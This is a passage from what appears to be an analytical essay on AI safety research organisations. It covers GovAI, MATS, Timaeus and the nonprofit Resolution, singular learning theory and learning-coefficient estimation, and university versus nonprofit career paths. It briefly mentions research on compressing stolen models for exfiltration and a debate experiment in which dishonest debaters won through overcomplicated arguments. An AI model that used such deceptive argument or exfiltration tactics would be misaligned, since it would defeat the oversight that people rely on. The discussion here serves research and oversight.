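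| Training | GovAI counts 81 three-month fellows in 2025 | Longterm Wiki mentions field-building for machine learning researchers | MATS runs 12-week fellowships |
| Colleagues and reviewers | GovAI published in *Science* and at a leading machine learning conference | Longterm Wiki counts 13 academic papers by late 2023 | MATS counts more than 160 papers by its fellows |
| Public standing | GovAI gave up its status as an Oxford centre | Gleave kept a role in CHAI's workshops | utilistrutil and colleagues record the loss of the SERI name |
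| Fast hiring and spending | GovAI reported more flexibility | Longterm Wiki gives 12 staff after about 18 months | SERI had BERI's help from the start |
| Engineers and computing | GovAI spent 10% on facilities and equipment, mostly rent | FAR.AI's home page promises researchers infrastructure | MATS gives technical fellows up to $16,000 of computing a month |
| Choice of problems by mission | GovAI set up two new research teams in 2025 | Foresight Institute describes an earlier focus on new alignment agendas | SERI began with theory, which is now one topic among several |

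All three organisations have the advantages of a nonprofit, though GovAI has little use for computing. They have also replaced some of what universities offer. Researchers outside universities can submit papers to the same journals and conferences, and GovAI no longer seems to need Oxford's name to attract people. It received 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025, more than 200 per place. One of its directors also served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

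The three organisations lack secure posts and long training. Their mentorships last twelve weeks, or a year with an extension, while CHAI's doctoral students took five and a half years. Short training matters less for policy research or experiments than for mathematics, where a newcomer may need years to reach the open problems. None of the three is therefore a good model for theorists who want to train successors.

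### Whether leaving caused the growth

The groups in these histories are well known because they survived, so the histories do not show that groups generally do better once they leave a university. A nonprofit that fails stops publishing annual reports, and its donors have little reason to write about it.

Suppose ten groups of equal size leave universities, six close within five years and the other four quadruple in size. The surviving groups' reports will show fourfold growth, but the total size of all ten, counting the closed groups as zero, has grown by only 60 percent.

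Donors can sometimes ignore how often spin-outs fail. Manifund, a charity that lets chosen individuals give away its donors' money, argues in *Regranting in 2026* that a few successes can prove the value of its grants. It estimates that an early $143,000 stake in Timaeus is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all such grants. If that valuation is right, the failures don't matter much to Manifund, because it can lose no more on each than it gave. A professor who is thinking of resigning does need to know the failure rate, because he or she has only one career.

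MATS is well placed to help answer this, since it reports that its alumni have co-founded more than 30 organisations and research teams. A count of how many have since closed would be more informative than the list of successes. Its alumni survey is less useful because people who did well were more likely to reply, according to the analysis of the survey.

Funding and interest also grew across the whole field. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), another nonprofit that works on governance, grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. That is a 40 percent increase, compared with 33 percent at GovAI. Applications to GovAI's fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, but the break with Oxford probably did not cause this rise because it happened too long before.

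MATS also grew quickly before it became independent. Open Philanthropy's support rose from $195,000 for the first cohort to about $3.6 million for the third, an eighteenfold increase in one year, while the programme still carried SERI's name. This suggests that growth depended on having a charity to handle the money. FHI had also once grown quickly inside Oxford.

The best evidence that leaving helped comes from comparing GovAI with FHI, the group it left. The two had shared a host and many donors, and had similar interests. FHI could not hire freely and closed in 2024, while GovAI doubled its staff in the two years to the end of 2025. GovAI would probably have shrunk or closed if it had stayed. But this comparison only shows the value of leaving a host that has stopped a group from hiring, not that nonprofits are better than universities in general.

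The closest any of these three organisations has come to returning to a university is one person's partial return. Robert Trager led GovAI's strategic modelling team when GovAI relaunched. By 2025 he was co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and a senior research fellow at Oxford's school of government, while still leading GovAI's work on international governance, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). He evidently still valued a university post. His case also suggests that Oxford's objection in 2021 was to Dafoe's job at an AI company, since the university now accepts someone with a second role at GovAI.

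### Why it helped to start in a university

Universities gave GovAI and FAR.AI several years to develop before they had to support themselves, so neither had to persuade a donor to back an unknown organisation. GovAI and its predecessors spent five years at Yale and Oxford, where they published a research agenda that helped define the field and assembled the people who later ran the nonprofit, including Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group. Gleave had more than five years at CHAI to learn how to lead research and to meet future colleagues.

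Starting in a university also makes failure less harmful to the founders' careers. If GovAI's first projects had failed, Dafoe would still have been a professor. Gleave could have finished his doctorate and taken another job.

The case is weaker for MATS. SERI's name probably reassured the first applicants, who had no other reason to trust a new programme. But the trial was cheap because it was short and BERI already existed, and neither advantage came from Stanford.

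New groups can now get much of this outside universities. A researcher with an untested idea can apply to MATS, which in its latest round offered $6,400 a month, housing and a mentor, and then ask a funder such as Manifund for a first grant. Timaeus started with such a grant, and its founders included a MATS alumnus. Someone who wants to test an idea for a few months therefore needs a university less than Dafoe or Gleave did, but a mathematician who needs five years to develop an idea still has few alternatives.

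## Joint papers by university mathematicians and nonprofit staff

Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and a budget of $145,000, nearly all of it from Manifund. By early 2025 it had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. Its research agenda came from Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Murfet kept his university post at first, and he and his group wrote papers with Timaeus's remote staff. They talked mostly in online seminars and on a chat server.

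Because neither side paid the other's people, the arrangement left few administrative records. The papers are the best evidence of what each side contributed.

### The mathematics they share

Counting parameters is a poor way to measure the complexity of a singular model, such as a neural network, because many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the count with a number that depends on how many settings are nearly as good as the best one.

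The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible parameter settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. Each region of settings has a free energy, and the regions with the lowest free energy end up with most of the belief. Watanabe proved that, when there is a lot of data, the free energy is

n·L(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a random remainder that does not grow with n. In this formula,

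- n is the number of training examples,
- w₀ is the best parameter setting,
- L(w₀) is the average loss, or error, per example at that setting,
- λ is the learning coefficient,
- m is a whole number, the multiplicity, and
- log is the natural logarithm.

The term n·L(w₀) measures how badly the model fits the data, and the terms with λ and m penalize complexity. An ordinary model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1. A singular model often has a lower λ, so in this theory, as Levine explains, simplicity means a smaller λ rather than fewer parameters.

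A simple example is a network with two weights, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the right answer is always zero, its average loss is proportional to w₁²w₂². The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the settings with zero loss form a cross. An ordinary two-parameter model with the loss w₁² + w₂² has zero loss only at the origin.

The values of λ and m come from how quickly the set of nearly perfect settings shrinks as the tolerance ε gets smaller. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the settings near the cross with w₁²w₂² below ε cover an area of

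4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The power of ε gives λ = 1/2. The logarithm appears to the power m − 1 = 1, so m = 2. For the ordinary model, the nearly perfect settings form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the cross-shaped region covers 5.6 percent of the square and the disc covers less than 0.01 percent.

The table gives the complexity penalty for each loss when n = 1,000,000.

| Loss | λ | m | λ log n | (m − 1) log log n | Penalty |
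|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 13.8 | 0 | 13.8 |

Both models have two parameters. If they fit the data equally well and the remainders are equal, a Bayesian learner would assign the singular one about 13,800 times the probability of the other.

A low λ is different from a gentle slope. The loss aw₁² + bw₂² has λ = 1 for any positive a and b, however steep or shallow they make it, because each of its two directions adds 1/2. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the weight adds 1/4, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

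Alignment researchers care about λ because two networks with the same loss could behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, for example, if one memorised its training examples and the other learned a general rule. Timaeus hopes to use the theory to tell such networks apart.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for only a few kinds of model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a way to estimate it for a trained network. They defined a local version of λ, which considers only settings near the weights w* that training actually found. Their method explores those settings step by step:

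1. Start at w*.
2. Take a small batch of training data and move the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.
3. Pull the weights slightly back towards w*.
4. Add a little random noise to every weight.
5. Record the loss, then repeat steps 2 to 4 hundreds or thousands of times.

The estimate is then

(n ÷ log n) × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*)

With a million training examples, n ÷ log n is about 72,400, so if the average loss rises from 3.000 at w* to 3.001 during sampling, the estimate of λ is about 72. A network with many unused directions gets a lower estimate because the noise mostly moves its weights in ways that don't affect the loss.

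The method uses small batches to keep the computation manageable, but this removes the mathematical guarantee that the sampling is unbiased. It also replaces a strict boundary with a pull towards w*. Lau and colleagues conjecture, without a full proof, that the right strength of pull leaves the answer unchanged. If the pull is too weak, the sampler can move to a better solution and measure the wrong place.

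### Two papers finished before the launch

Murfet, his Melbourne colleague Susan Wei and a student, Edmund Lau, wrote the first version of the Lau paper, dated August 2023. It recovered the true λ only in toy models with two parameters. In models with about 2 million parameters, repeated runs gave similar estimates, but nobody knew whether those estimates were right.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues tested the theory itself on a small network first studied at Anthropic. The network compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A hexagon means that the network represents all six inputs, while a pentagon means that it leaves one out.

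| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The hexagon needs exact values for three more parameters, each of which adds 1/2 to λ. With little data, its complexity penalty outweighs its better fit, so a Bayesian learner should favour the pentagon. The advantage in fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, but the extra penalty grows only with log n. Chen and colleagues predicted from the free energy formula that the learner would switch to the hexagon at about 600 examples. In their experiments it switched between 600 and 700.

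This result is stronger than most in the field because the theory predicted a number that the experiment could have contradicted. But developers train real networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, rather than by Bayesian learning. When the team trained the toy network this way, it paused at the polygons the theory describes, but they never saw it jump from the pentagon to the hexagon. They conjecture that the sudden changes in ordinary training have Bayesian counterparts.

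Four of the five authors were at Melbourne, and the fifth, Jake Mendel, listed no employer. Wei had an unrestricted gift from Google and a fellowship from the Australian Research Council, a government funder. Jesse Hoogland, who soon afterwards helped launch Timaeus, appears only in the acknowledgements.

Timaeus acknowledged in early 2024 that the first two papers on its list were mostly or entirely finished before it launched. The university group therefore already had the theory, an estimator and a confirmed prediction, but had not yet shown that any of this worked in larger networks.

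### Two papers with Timaeus staff

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) tested the accuracy of the estimates on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. Such networks are too simple to do anything useful, but the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had already worked out their exact λ. Zach Furman worked at Timaeus and Lau was still a Melbourne student, and the paper credits them equally.

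The two built random linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched the true values. In a small nonlinear network, their sampler also agreed almost exactly with a slower one that uses all the data at every step.

In a third test, Furman and Lau multiplied the weights in one layer by a constant and divided those in the next layer by it, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The estimate also stayed the same as they varied the constant over eight orders of magnitude. Some older measures of complexity fail this test. For the estimate to pass, however, they had to adjust the sampler's step sizes by hand, using their knowledge of the constant.

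Later in 2024, a revision of the Lau paper added Furman and George Wang, both of Timaeus, as authors. It includes the same tests on linear networks, so a simple count of papers would include some of this work twice. The revision also covers an 18-layer image classifier. Training settings that raised the classifier's accuracy on new images, such as smaller batches, also lowered its estimated λ. The true λ of this network is unknown, so the team could only compare estimates with one another.

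In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language. They trained a small language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated λ from copies of it saved during training. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for what the model had learned in each stage.

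| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next word or word fragment from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common phrases and starts to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Builds the first part of a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences |
| 8,500–17,000 | Completes that mechanism and makes better use of earlier text |
| After 17,000 | None found |

A second model, which learned to solve regression problems, also had five stages. The curvature of its loss, an older and simpler measure, did not show clear boundaries between them.

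Hoogland and colleagues call this preliminary evidence and don't claim that changes in λ cause the changes in behaviour. In some stages λ fell, meaning the model became simpler, which their account of learning does not fully explain. They used the batch size instead of n in the estimator, because the full n would have required much longer sampling. For the language model this reduced the factor n ÷ log n to about 22, so the estimates are more useful for comparing saved copies than as absolute values.

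The paper states what each author did:

- Hoogland and Wang, both at Timaeus, led the coding and experiments.
- Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, who divided his time on the project between Timaeus, Oxford and independent work, led the writing of the final text.
- Liam Carroll, apparently an independent researcher, assisted with the regression experiments.
- Wei, by then at Monash University, advised on technical details, including the assumptions behind the estimates.
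- Murfet had the original idea of using λ to divide training into stages, and coordinated the project.

This is close to the division of labour one would hope for in a hybrid. Computing power was a small part of what the nonprofit added. Estimating λ for the main language model took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars to rent. Murfet would have had more trouble finding two people who could spend months on the code without also having to teach or finish a thesis.

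### From 100 million parameters to billions

Timaeus's staff spent much of 2024 making the method work on larger models. According to Timaeus, there were three obstacles:

- **Memory.** Sampling needs more memory than training. Engineers can spread the work over many processors with the same techniques that developers use to train large models.
- **Number of samples.** The staff had feared that a model with a thousand times as many parameters would need far more samples. A few hundred samples, drawn in a handful of separate runs, often gave consistent results.
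- **Settings.** The strength of the noise and of the pull towards w* both need tuning, and trying every combination on a large model is too expensive. Borrowing a technique from standard training software, which adapts the step size for each weight, made the results less sensitive to these choices.

This is mostly engineering, and a university mathematics department would have had little reason to hire people for it. Consistent results can still be wrong, because several runs can share the same flaw, and no one knows the true λ of a large language model to check them against.

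Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check. They proved that λ also determines how many extra bits an ideal code needs to describe data using a singular model. A network with a low λ should therefore be easier to compress. They tested this on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimates of λ were generally harder to compress. When the team compressed models by storing each weight with fewer digits, the relationship was roughly linear for much of training.

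The work also applies to security. Timaeus had begun a project with UK AISI on how far a thief could compress a stolen model, since a smaller file is easier to smuggle out of a company. By the time the compression paper appeared, Lau worked at UK AISI and Murfet at Timaeus.

*Patterning* (January 2026) tries to connect training data to the structure that forms inside a model. It combines λ with "susceptibilities", which measure how a model responds to small changes in its data. If this works on large models, developers might be able to choose training data that produces the internal structure they want, which would contribute to alignment much more directly than measuring complexity does.

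### How much the theory adds

Joar Skalse, who has also written papers with Stuart Russell, published a criticism of singular learning theory in 2023. He argued, among other things, that the theory's explanation of why networks find simple solutions is circular. The theory shows that a Bayesian learner favours solutions with a low λ, but λ measures only what is simple for that particular model.

Lau and colleagues largely conceded this and gave an example of their own. Suppose a model has one weight w, between 0 and 1, and computes

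w⁸ × (a simple function) + (1 − w⁸) × (a random lookup table)

The simple function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16. With a million training examples, their penalties are 6.9 and 0.9, so the learner would be biased towards the table. They replied that this model is contrived. In a real network, the weights work more like a program's source code than a dial between two ready-made functions, so a low λ might still correspond to simplicity in the everyday sense. This is plausible, but they had no proof and left it as a question for future work.

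The evidence from linear networks is also weaker than its scale suggests. Their redundancy is of a restricted kind, and λ follows from a simple count of dimensions. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that linear networks therefore don't show everything that can happen in other networks. An estimator that is accurate on a linear network with 100 million parameters could fail on a much smaller nonlinear one.

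A more demanding test came in November 2026 from three UCLA computer scientists outside the collaboration. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how a Pythia model with a billion parameters matches opening and closing brackets. They first interfered with parts of the model and observed the effect to identify which ones do the matching. They then measured the loss around each of the model's 144 components in all 154 saved copies and compared the two sets of results.

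Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampling settings moved each weight by several times its own size, so the sampler drew models whose predictions differed from those of the model under study. Strengthening the pull toward the original weights enough to prevent this made the result depend on the strength of the pull and hardly at all on the model. They had to design a new sampler that stays among weights that preserve the model's predictions.

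With this correction, the geometry did carry information about the mechanism. When the loss around a component became more sharply curved, the component usually became more important to the model's answers, with a median correlation of 0.51. However, much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, and curvature is a standard measure that researchers can compute without singular learning theory.

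This is the most serious problem for the theory's usefulness, because λ is supposed to capture what curvature misses. Hoogland's regression model is evidence that it sometimes does, but that model had only about 50,000 parameters. The UCLA test covered one skill, which the model had only partly learned (it chose the right closing bracket about 60 percent of the time). The test would be worth repeating on a skill that a model has fully learned.

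Timaeus acknowledged in its review of 2024 that validating the theory does not establish that it will make AI safer. It then aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in leading models within 6 to 12 months. The compression and patterning papers are steps toward that goal, but neither shows that a deployed system became safer.

### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in Berkeley in 2021, has looser ties with academics. Its team page lists several as outside collaborators, including Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at UT Austin.

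The centre wants to predict what a neural network will do from a written argument about its structure, without running it on huge numbers of inputs. Such arguments might reveal dangerous behaviour too rare for testing to find. Christiano and three others from the centre wrote one paper on this approach, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), with Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University.

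The paper is about a hypothetical estimator G, which takes a quantity Y and an argument π and returns an estimate, G(Y | π). Its authors argue that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors:

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

Suppose the estimator calculates that a network will fail on 100 inputs. If it can also calculate from the same argument that this figure is 5 too low, its estimate should have been 105. The paper proposes two stronger versions of this principle. It also identifies obstacles to building an estimator that is accurate on average, so the result is partly negative.

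A professor who writes papers with nonprofit staff gains colleagues who can work on the problem full time, and the nonprofit gains expertise it would otherwise have to hire. The arrangement costs little and is easy to start, but unlike the Melbourne group, it does not by itself train successive students in the subject.

### What author lists leave out

The table shows who wrote the papers on λ, by the employers they listed at the time.

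| Paper | University | Timaeus | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, first version, August 2023 | Lau, Murfet, Wei | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues, October 2023 | Chen, Lau, Murfet, Wei | None | Mendel |
| Furman and Lau, February 2024 | Lau | Furman | None |
| Hoogland and colleagues, February 2024 | Murfet, Wei, Farrugia-Roberts | Hoogland, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts | Carroll |
| Lau and colleagues, revised version, 2024 | Lau, Murfet, Wei | Furman, Wang | None |
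| Urdshals and colleagues, October 2025 | None | Urdshals, Hoogland, van Wingerden, Murfet | Lau |

Timaeus staff made up a larger share of the authors as the work moved from proofs and toy models to large experiments. This fits the needs Timaeus reported. In early 2024 it had six people, paid them well below the usual rates in AI safety, and said it mainly lacked senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects. Murfet and Wei could do that without drawing a salary from Timaeus.

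The university contributed engineering as well as theory. Lau, a university student, built much of the original estimator and ran experiments with Furman. Author lists also leave out advice. Furman and Lau thank Murfet and Wei for "invaluable advice", but neither adviser is an author of that paper. The heuristic estimators paper lists its five authors alphabetically, as is usual in theoretical computer science, so a reader can't tell from the order how much Lincoln contributed.

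A researcher's listed employer does not always fund the work. Furman, listed at Timaeus, had support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on existential risks. Carroll had funding from Lightspeed Grants, and Hoogland and Wang did part of their work on a fellowship. A donor who looked only at affiliations would overestimate how much Timaeus's budget contributed to these results.

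Timaeus's summaries can also make it unclear who did what. In its review of 2024, Timaeus calls the estimation method "our foundational work", although the university group had published the first version before Timaeus existed. The description is fair for the later tests, which Timaeus's staff helped to run.

Academic publishing gave the nonprofit's staff access to expert reviewers. The Lau paper appeared at a selective statistics and machine learning conference in 2025. That year, a leading machine learning conference highlighted another joint paper on how parts of a language model specialise.

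The university's largest contribution may be training, which is the hardest to see in the table. Carroll, listed as an outsider in 2024, had written a master's thesis on the subject at Melbourne three years earlier. The 2025 compression paper lists no university, but Lau and Murfet had developed its central measurement at Melbourne.

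## How the Timaeus collaboration became part of a large nonprofit

When Timaeus launched in October 2023, Daniel Murfet was both its research director and a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, so he connected the two sides of the collaboration. In early 2025 he gave up his tenured post to work for Timaeus full time. In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to found a much larger nonprofit, now called Resolution.

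The people who knew this hybrid best twice chose to move further from the university. Their choices are useful evidence because a person giving up tenure has probably considered the alternatives more carefully than a survey respondent would.

### Murfet's resignation

Murfet has published very little about why he left Melbourne. In *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a short profile for the MATS mentoring programme, he lists his earlier work in algebraic geometry, logic and mathematical physics. About his departure, he says only that he left academia to direct AI safety research at Timaeus.

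The circumstances suggest some motives. Timaeus had reported a shortage of senior people who could lead projects, and by early 2025 it was growing from eight staff towards twelve. A professor with a full-time post would have struggled to direct that many people, even if Melbourne's limits on outside work were looser than those at American universities. Timaeus also expected 2025 to be a pivotal year for theoretical alignment research, which would have seemed a reason not to wait.

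Location may have mattered too. Timaeus expected to settle in Berkeley or London, according to an advertisement for jobs starting in April 2025. The same advertisement offered researchers and engineers $70,000 to $140,000 a year, so Murfet probably did not leave mainly for the money.

### The merger

Timaeus and AISI were already working together on a project about stolen models and on whether singular learning theory could distinguish a model that has memorised the answers to a test from one that can solve the problems. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, then decided to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a nonprofit there, as he explained in *Reflections on AISI*. The timing of the merger therefore depended partly on his family circumstances.

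Irving, Murfet and five colleagues launched the organisation as Sequent. According to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, they renamed it two weeks later because a friend's startup already had that name. The new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that Watanabe used to build singular learning theory.

Resolution has a federated structure. A few research directors each control the direction, hiring and culture of one research area, and all report to Irving. The founders hope this will preserve the focus of a small team inside a large organisation.

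Coefficient Giving soon gave Resolution a $160 million grant, 64 times Timaeus's budget for 2025 and roughly four times the total that the Alignment Project's first round awarded to more than 60 projects. Of the grant, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution has not announced how many years the money is meant to last.

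According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution had office space and almost 30 staff by early August and was looking for a chief operating officer. The founders originally aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

### Why the founders wanted one large organisation

The founders' main reason is that they think there is little time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which Reed dates to 29 June 2026, Irving said superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years. Someone who started a doctorate in 2026 would probably finish too late to help on that schedule.

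AI models can also do some of the research themselves. Irving argues that theory suits automation especially well because a proof can be checked, whereas an experiment can give a misleading result. The launch post cites AI models' recent refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The founders concede that models still lack the judgement to choose which theorems are worth proving, and that this makes some mistakes very hard to catch. They therefore want experienced theorists to guide the models and engineers to build the systems the models work in. A group like Timaeus could not come close to affording the computing this would require.

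Resolution also expects AI companies to withhold some of their best models from the public for long periods. The companies may refuse to share these models with an outside group that lacks strong security. A large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. The founders also expect one large organisation to raise large donations more easily than several small organisations would.

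Their last reason is daily contact between research areas. AISI's alignment team worked on scalable oversight, which covers methods for using AI models to supervise models more capable than people. In debate, one of these methods, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that honest arguments will usually win.

Irving described an experiment in which Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, tested this with human debaters and physics problems. Some dishonest debaters won by building an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, so the honest debater could only object that there must be one.

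Debate therefore works only if models can spot the flaws that matter, which depends on what they learn in training. Singular learning theory might help to predict this. It might also show developers when in training to intervene, but they would need oversight methods to work out what behaviour to aim for. In Irving's two to three years, the two groups could exchange ideas more than 100 times if they met weekly, but only four to six times if they met every six months.

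These reasons explain much better why a small nonprofit would join a large one than why a professor would leave a university. The founders say AI coding agents improved enough in late 2025 to make automated experiments feasible, but Murfet had resigned months earlier. They also say some alignment problems are best tackled in academia, and their only real criticism of it is a remark about research moving at "academic speed".

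### The university ties that continued

Murfet kept working with university mathematicians after he left. In November and December 2025 he organised a six-week programme at the University of Sydney with Susan Wei, his former Melbourne colleague, and the mathematician Geordie Williamson. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* lists about 30 talks and discussions. The organisers wanted to help mathematicians who were interested in AI safety but did not know where to start.

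The speakers included the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, Peter Bartlett of Berkeley and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Timaeus could hardly have gathered such a group in Australia without a university institute as host. Chris Elliott also presented joint work with Timaeus on applying the learning coefficient, λ, to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

In one talk, Ronan Hitchcock addressed a weakness in the Melbourne group's method for estimating λ. Nobody fully understands which settings the method's sampler reaches in large networks. Hitchcock proposed a way to calculate how long a sampler takes to leave a given neighbourhood, and worked out the answer for two special kinds of loss function. The UCLA computer scientists later ran into this problem in a model with a billion parameters. Universities are good at supporting slow, exact mathematics like Hitchcock's.

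The Melbourne group itself has largely dispersed. The table shows where the main authors of the early papers went.

| Person | Post in 2023 or early 2024 | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Murfet | Melbourne mathematician and Timaeus research director | Resolution |
| Susan Wei | Melbourne | Monash University |
| Edmund Lau | Melbourne doctoral student | UK AISI |
| Zhongtian Chen | Melbourne doctoral student | Unclear |
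| Jesse Hoogland | Timaeus | Resolution |
| Zach Furman | Timaeus | Listed at Melbourne |

Lau's thesis included the work linking λ to compression. He then took a leading role at AISI in the Alignment Project's call for learning theory research, so a student from the hybrid arrangement helped decide what other university groups should work on. Furman seems to have moved from the nonprofit to the university, although the Future of Life Institute's *Zachary Furman* gives no date for his Melbourne post.

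There seems to be no public record of who took over Murfet's remaining students or whether Melbourne replaced him. The Sydney programme still listed him under Melbourne, which may reflect an honorary title or an old affiliation. Resolution has staff in Melbourne, but they work remotely.

Murfet has also kept a tie to academic publishing, sharing an announcement from the Alignment Journal, which has begun inviting papers for review. If the journal succeeds, theorists at nonprofits will have reviewers with expertise in their subject, one of the things universities used to offer them.

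### What the founders concede

Resolution's founders admit that the field has too few experienced researchers and that they may make the shortage worse by hiring them. The grant adds to this risk because part of the $52 million depends on successful hiring. Resolution also pays much more than universities and most nonprofits do.

Resolution has already recruited a team of theorists. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he was joining with Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to continue the tradition of the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with projects on how minds form concepts, when agents can trust each other and the foundations of game theory.

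The launch post also said that Resolution did not plan to hire or develop people who still needed substantial mentoring. The founders acknowledged that healthy sciences depend on contact between generations and asked for ideas about postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas.

This policy has softened a little, and Gillen's team plans to hire interns and junior researchers later. Some Resolution staff also help to train newcomers elsewhere. MATS has mentor profiles for a research scientist (*David Demitri Africa*) and a co-founder (*Alex Holness-Tofts*), though a twelve-week MATS fellowship is rarely long enough to learn algebraic geometry.

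AISI also lost the people who ran the first round of the Alignment Project, which paid for theory at dozens of universities. Holness-Tofts had led its strategy and operations. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his AISI team had bet on building up the field, and that Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines". AISI has said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It has not linked this to the departures, but they probably made a second round harder to run.

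### Doubts about Resolution

Few outsiders have criticised Resolution in any detail. Readers who commented on its launch post mostly welcomed it, though one wanted it to study what goals a powerful AI should have. In *Import AI 461*, Jack Clark praised its unusual choice of projects and its freedom to raise the alarm about AI companies. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies Resolution might have to criticise, so his praise for its independence counts for more than a donor's would.

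Gillen, who had just agreed to join, expressed the most pointed reservations. He thinks his team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he puts a higher priority on delaying superintelligence. He also worried that research on automating alignment could make AI more capable in general. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid this, but he wrote that his team's decision to join was not an endorsement of everything else there. Resolution's federated structure evidently lets its teams disagree in public, although it is too early to know whether that freedom would last through a serious dispute over money.

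Resolution may also be less independent of AI companies than it looks. Coefficient is its only funder so far, and Resolution hopes for more money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who get rich when Anthropic goes public. Stan (2026) describes the general problem in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writing about Redwood Research, another Coefficient grantee. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The same reasoning applies to Resolution. Resolution's founders stayed outside the companies partly because they "might need to yell", but a public warning that alignment is failing could lower the share prices on which their next grant depends.

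### Whether the hybrid failed

The collaboration does not appear to have failed. The group was still producing papers when Murfet left, and within a year of resigning he was running a programme with a former colleague inside another university. He also took the same research agenda with him.

The hybrid more plausibly served as a stage between a university idea and a funded programme. Melbourne paid for the slow early work on an unproven theory, and Timaeus then found the staff to test it on larger models. Resolution's founders present Murfet's agenda as one of the few in alignment to connect pure theory with practical uses in billion-parameter models, a claim he could not have made in 2023.

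But the $160 million is weak evidence that singular learning theory succeeded. The theory is only one of Resolution's research areas, and Irving's reputation and AISI's experience may have mattered more to the funder. Founders also have an incentive to describe a merger as progress. Their choices depended heavily on their belief that superintelligence is close, which would have made any university arrangement look too slow, however well it worked.

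The first reading is closer to the truth about training. At least three of the four Melbourne mathematicians who wrote the first two papers had left the university by the end of 2025. Timaeus had planned to pilot a Melbourne course on mathematical methods in AI safety in late 2024, but there is no sign of a lasting programme. This will hardly matter if superintelligence arrives in 2029, but if it takes until 2045, the lack of a department that could have produced a few specialists every year may badly hurt the field.

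Resolution could insure against the longer timeline by funding three university postdocs for five years. This would cost about $1.5 million, less than 2 percent of the committed part of its grant. It already has a small budget for grants to outside researchers but has not announced any university posts.

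## Evidence from independent institutes in basic science

Daniel Murfet had to choose between tenure at Melbourne and a full-time job at a nonprofit. Biologists and physicists at several older institutes have avoided this choice because a university agreed to treat them as its own professors even though another organisation paid them.

The Whitehead Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had an affiliation agreement with MIT since 1982. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute employs biologists who work in other institutions' laboratories. The Perimeter Institute in Ontario shares physicists and students with the University of Waterloo, and the Arc Institute in Palo Alto recruits biologists from Stanford, Berkeley and UC San Francisco. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, has no students of its own. Perimeter and the Institute for Advanced Study are the closest comparisons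 for alignment theory, since their staff mostly need offices, blackboards and colleagues.

### Who employs the scientists and who teaches the students

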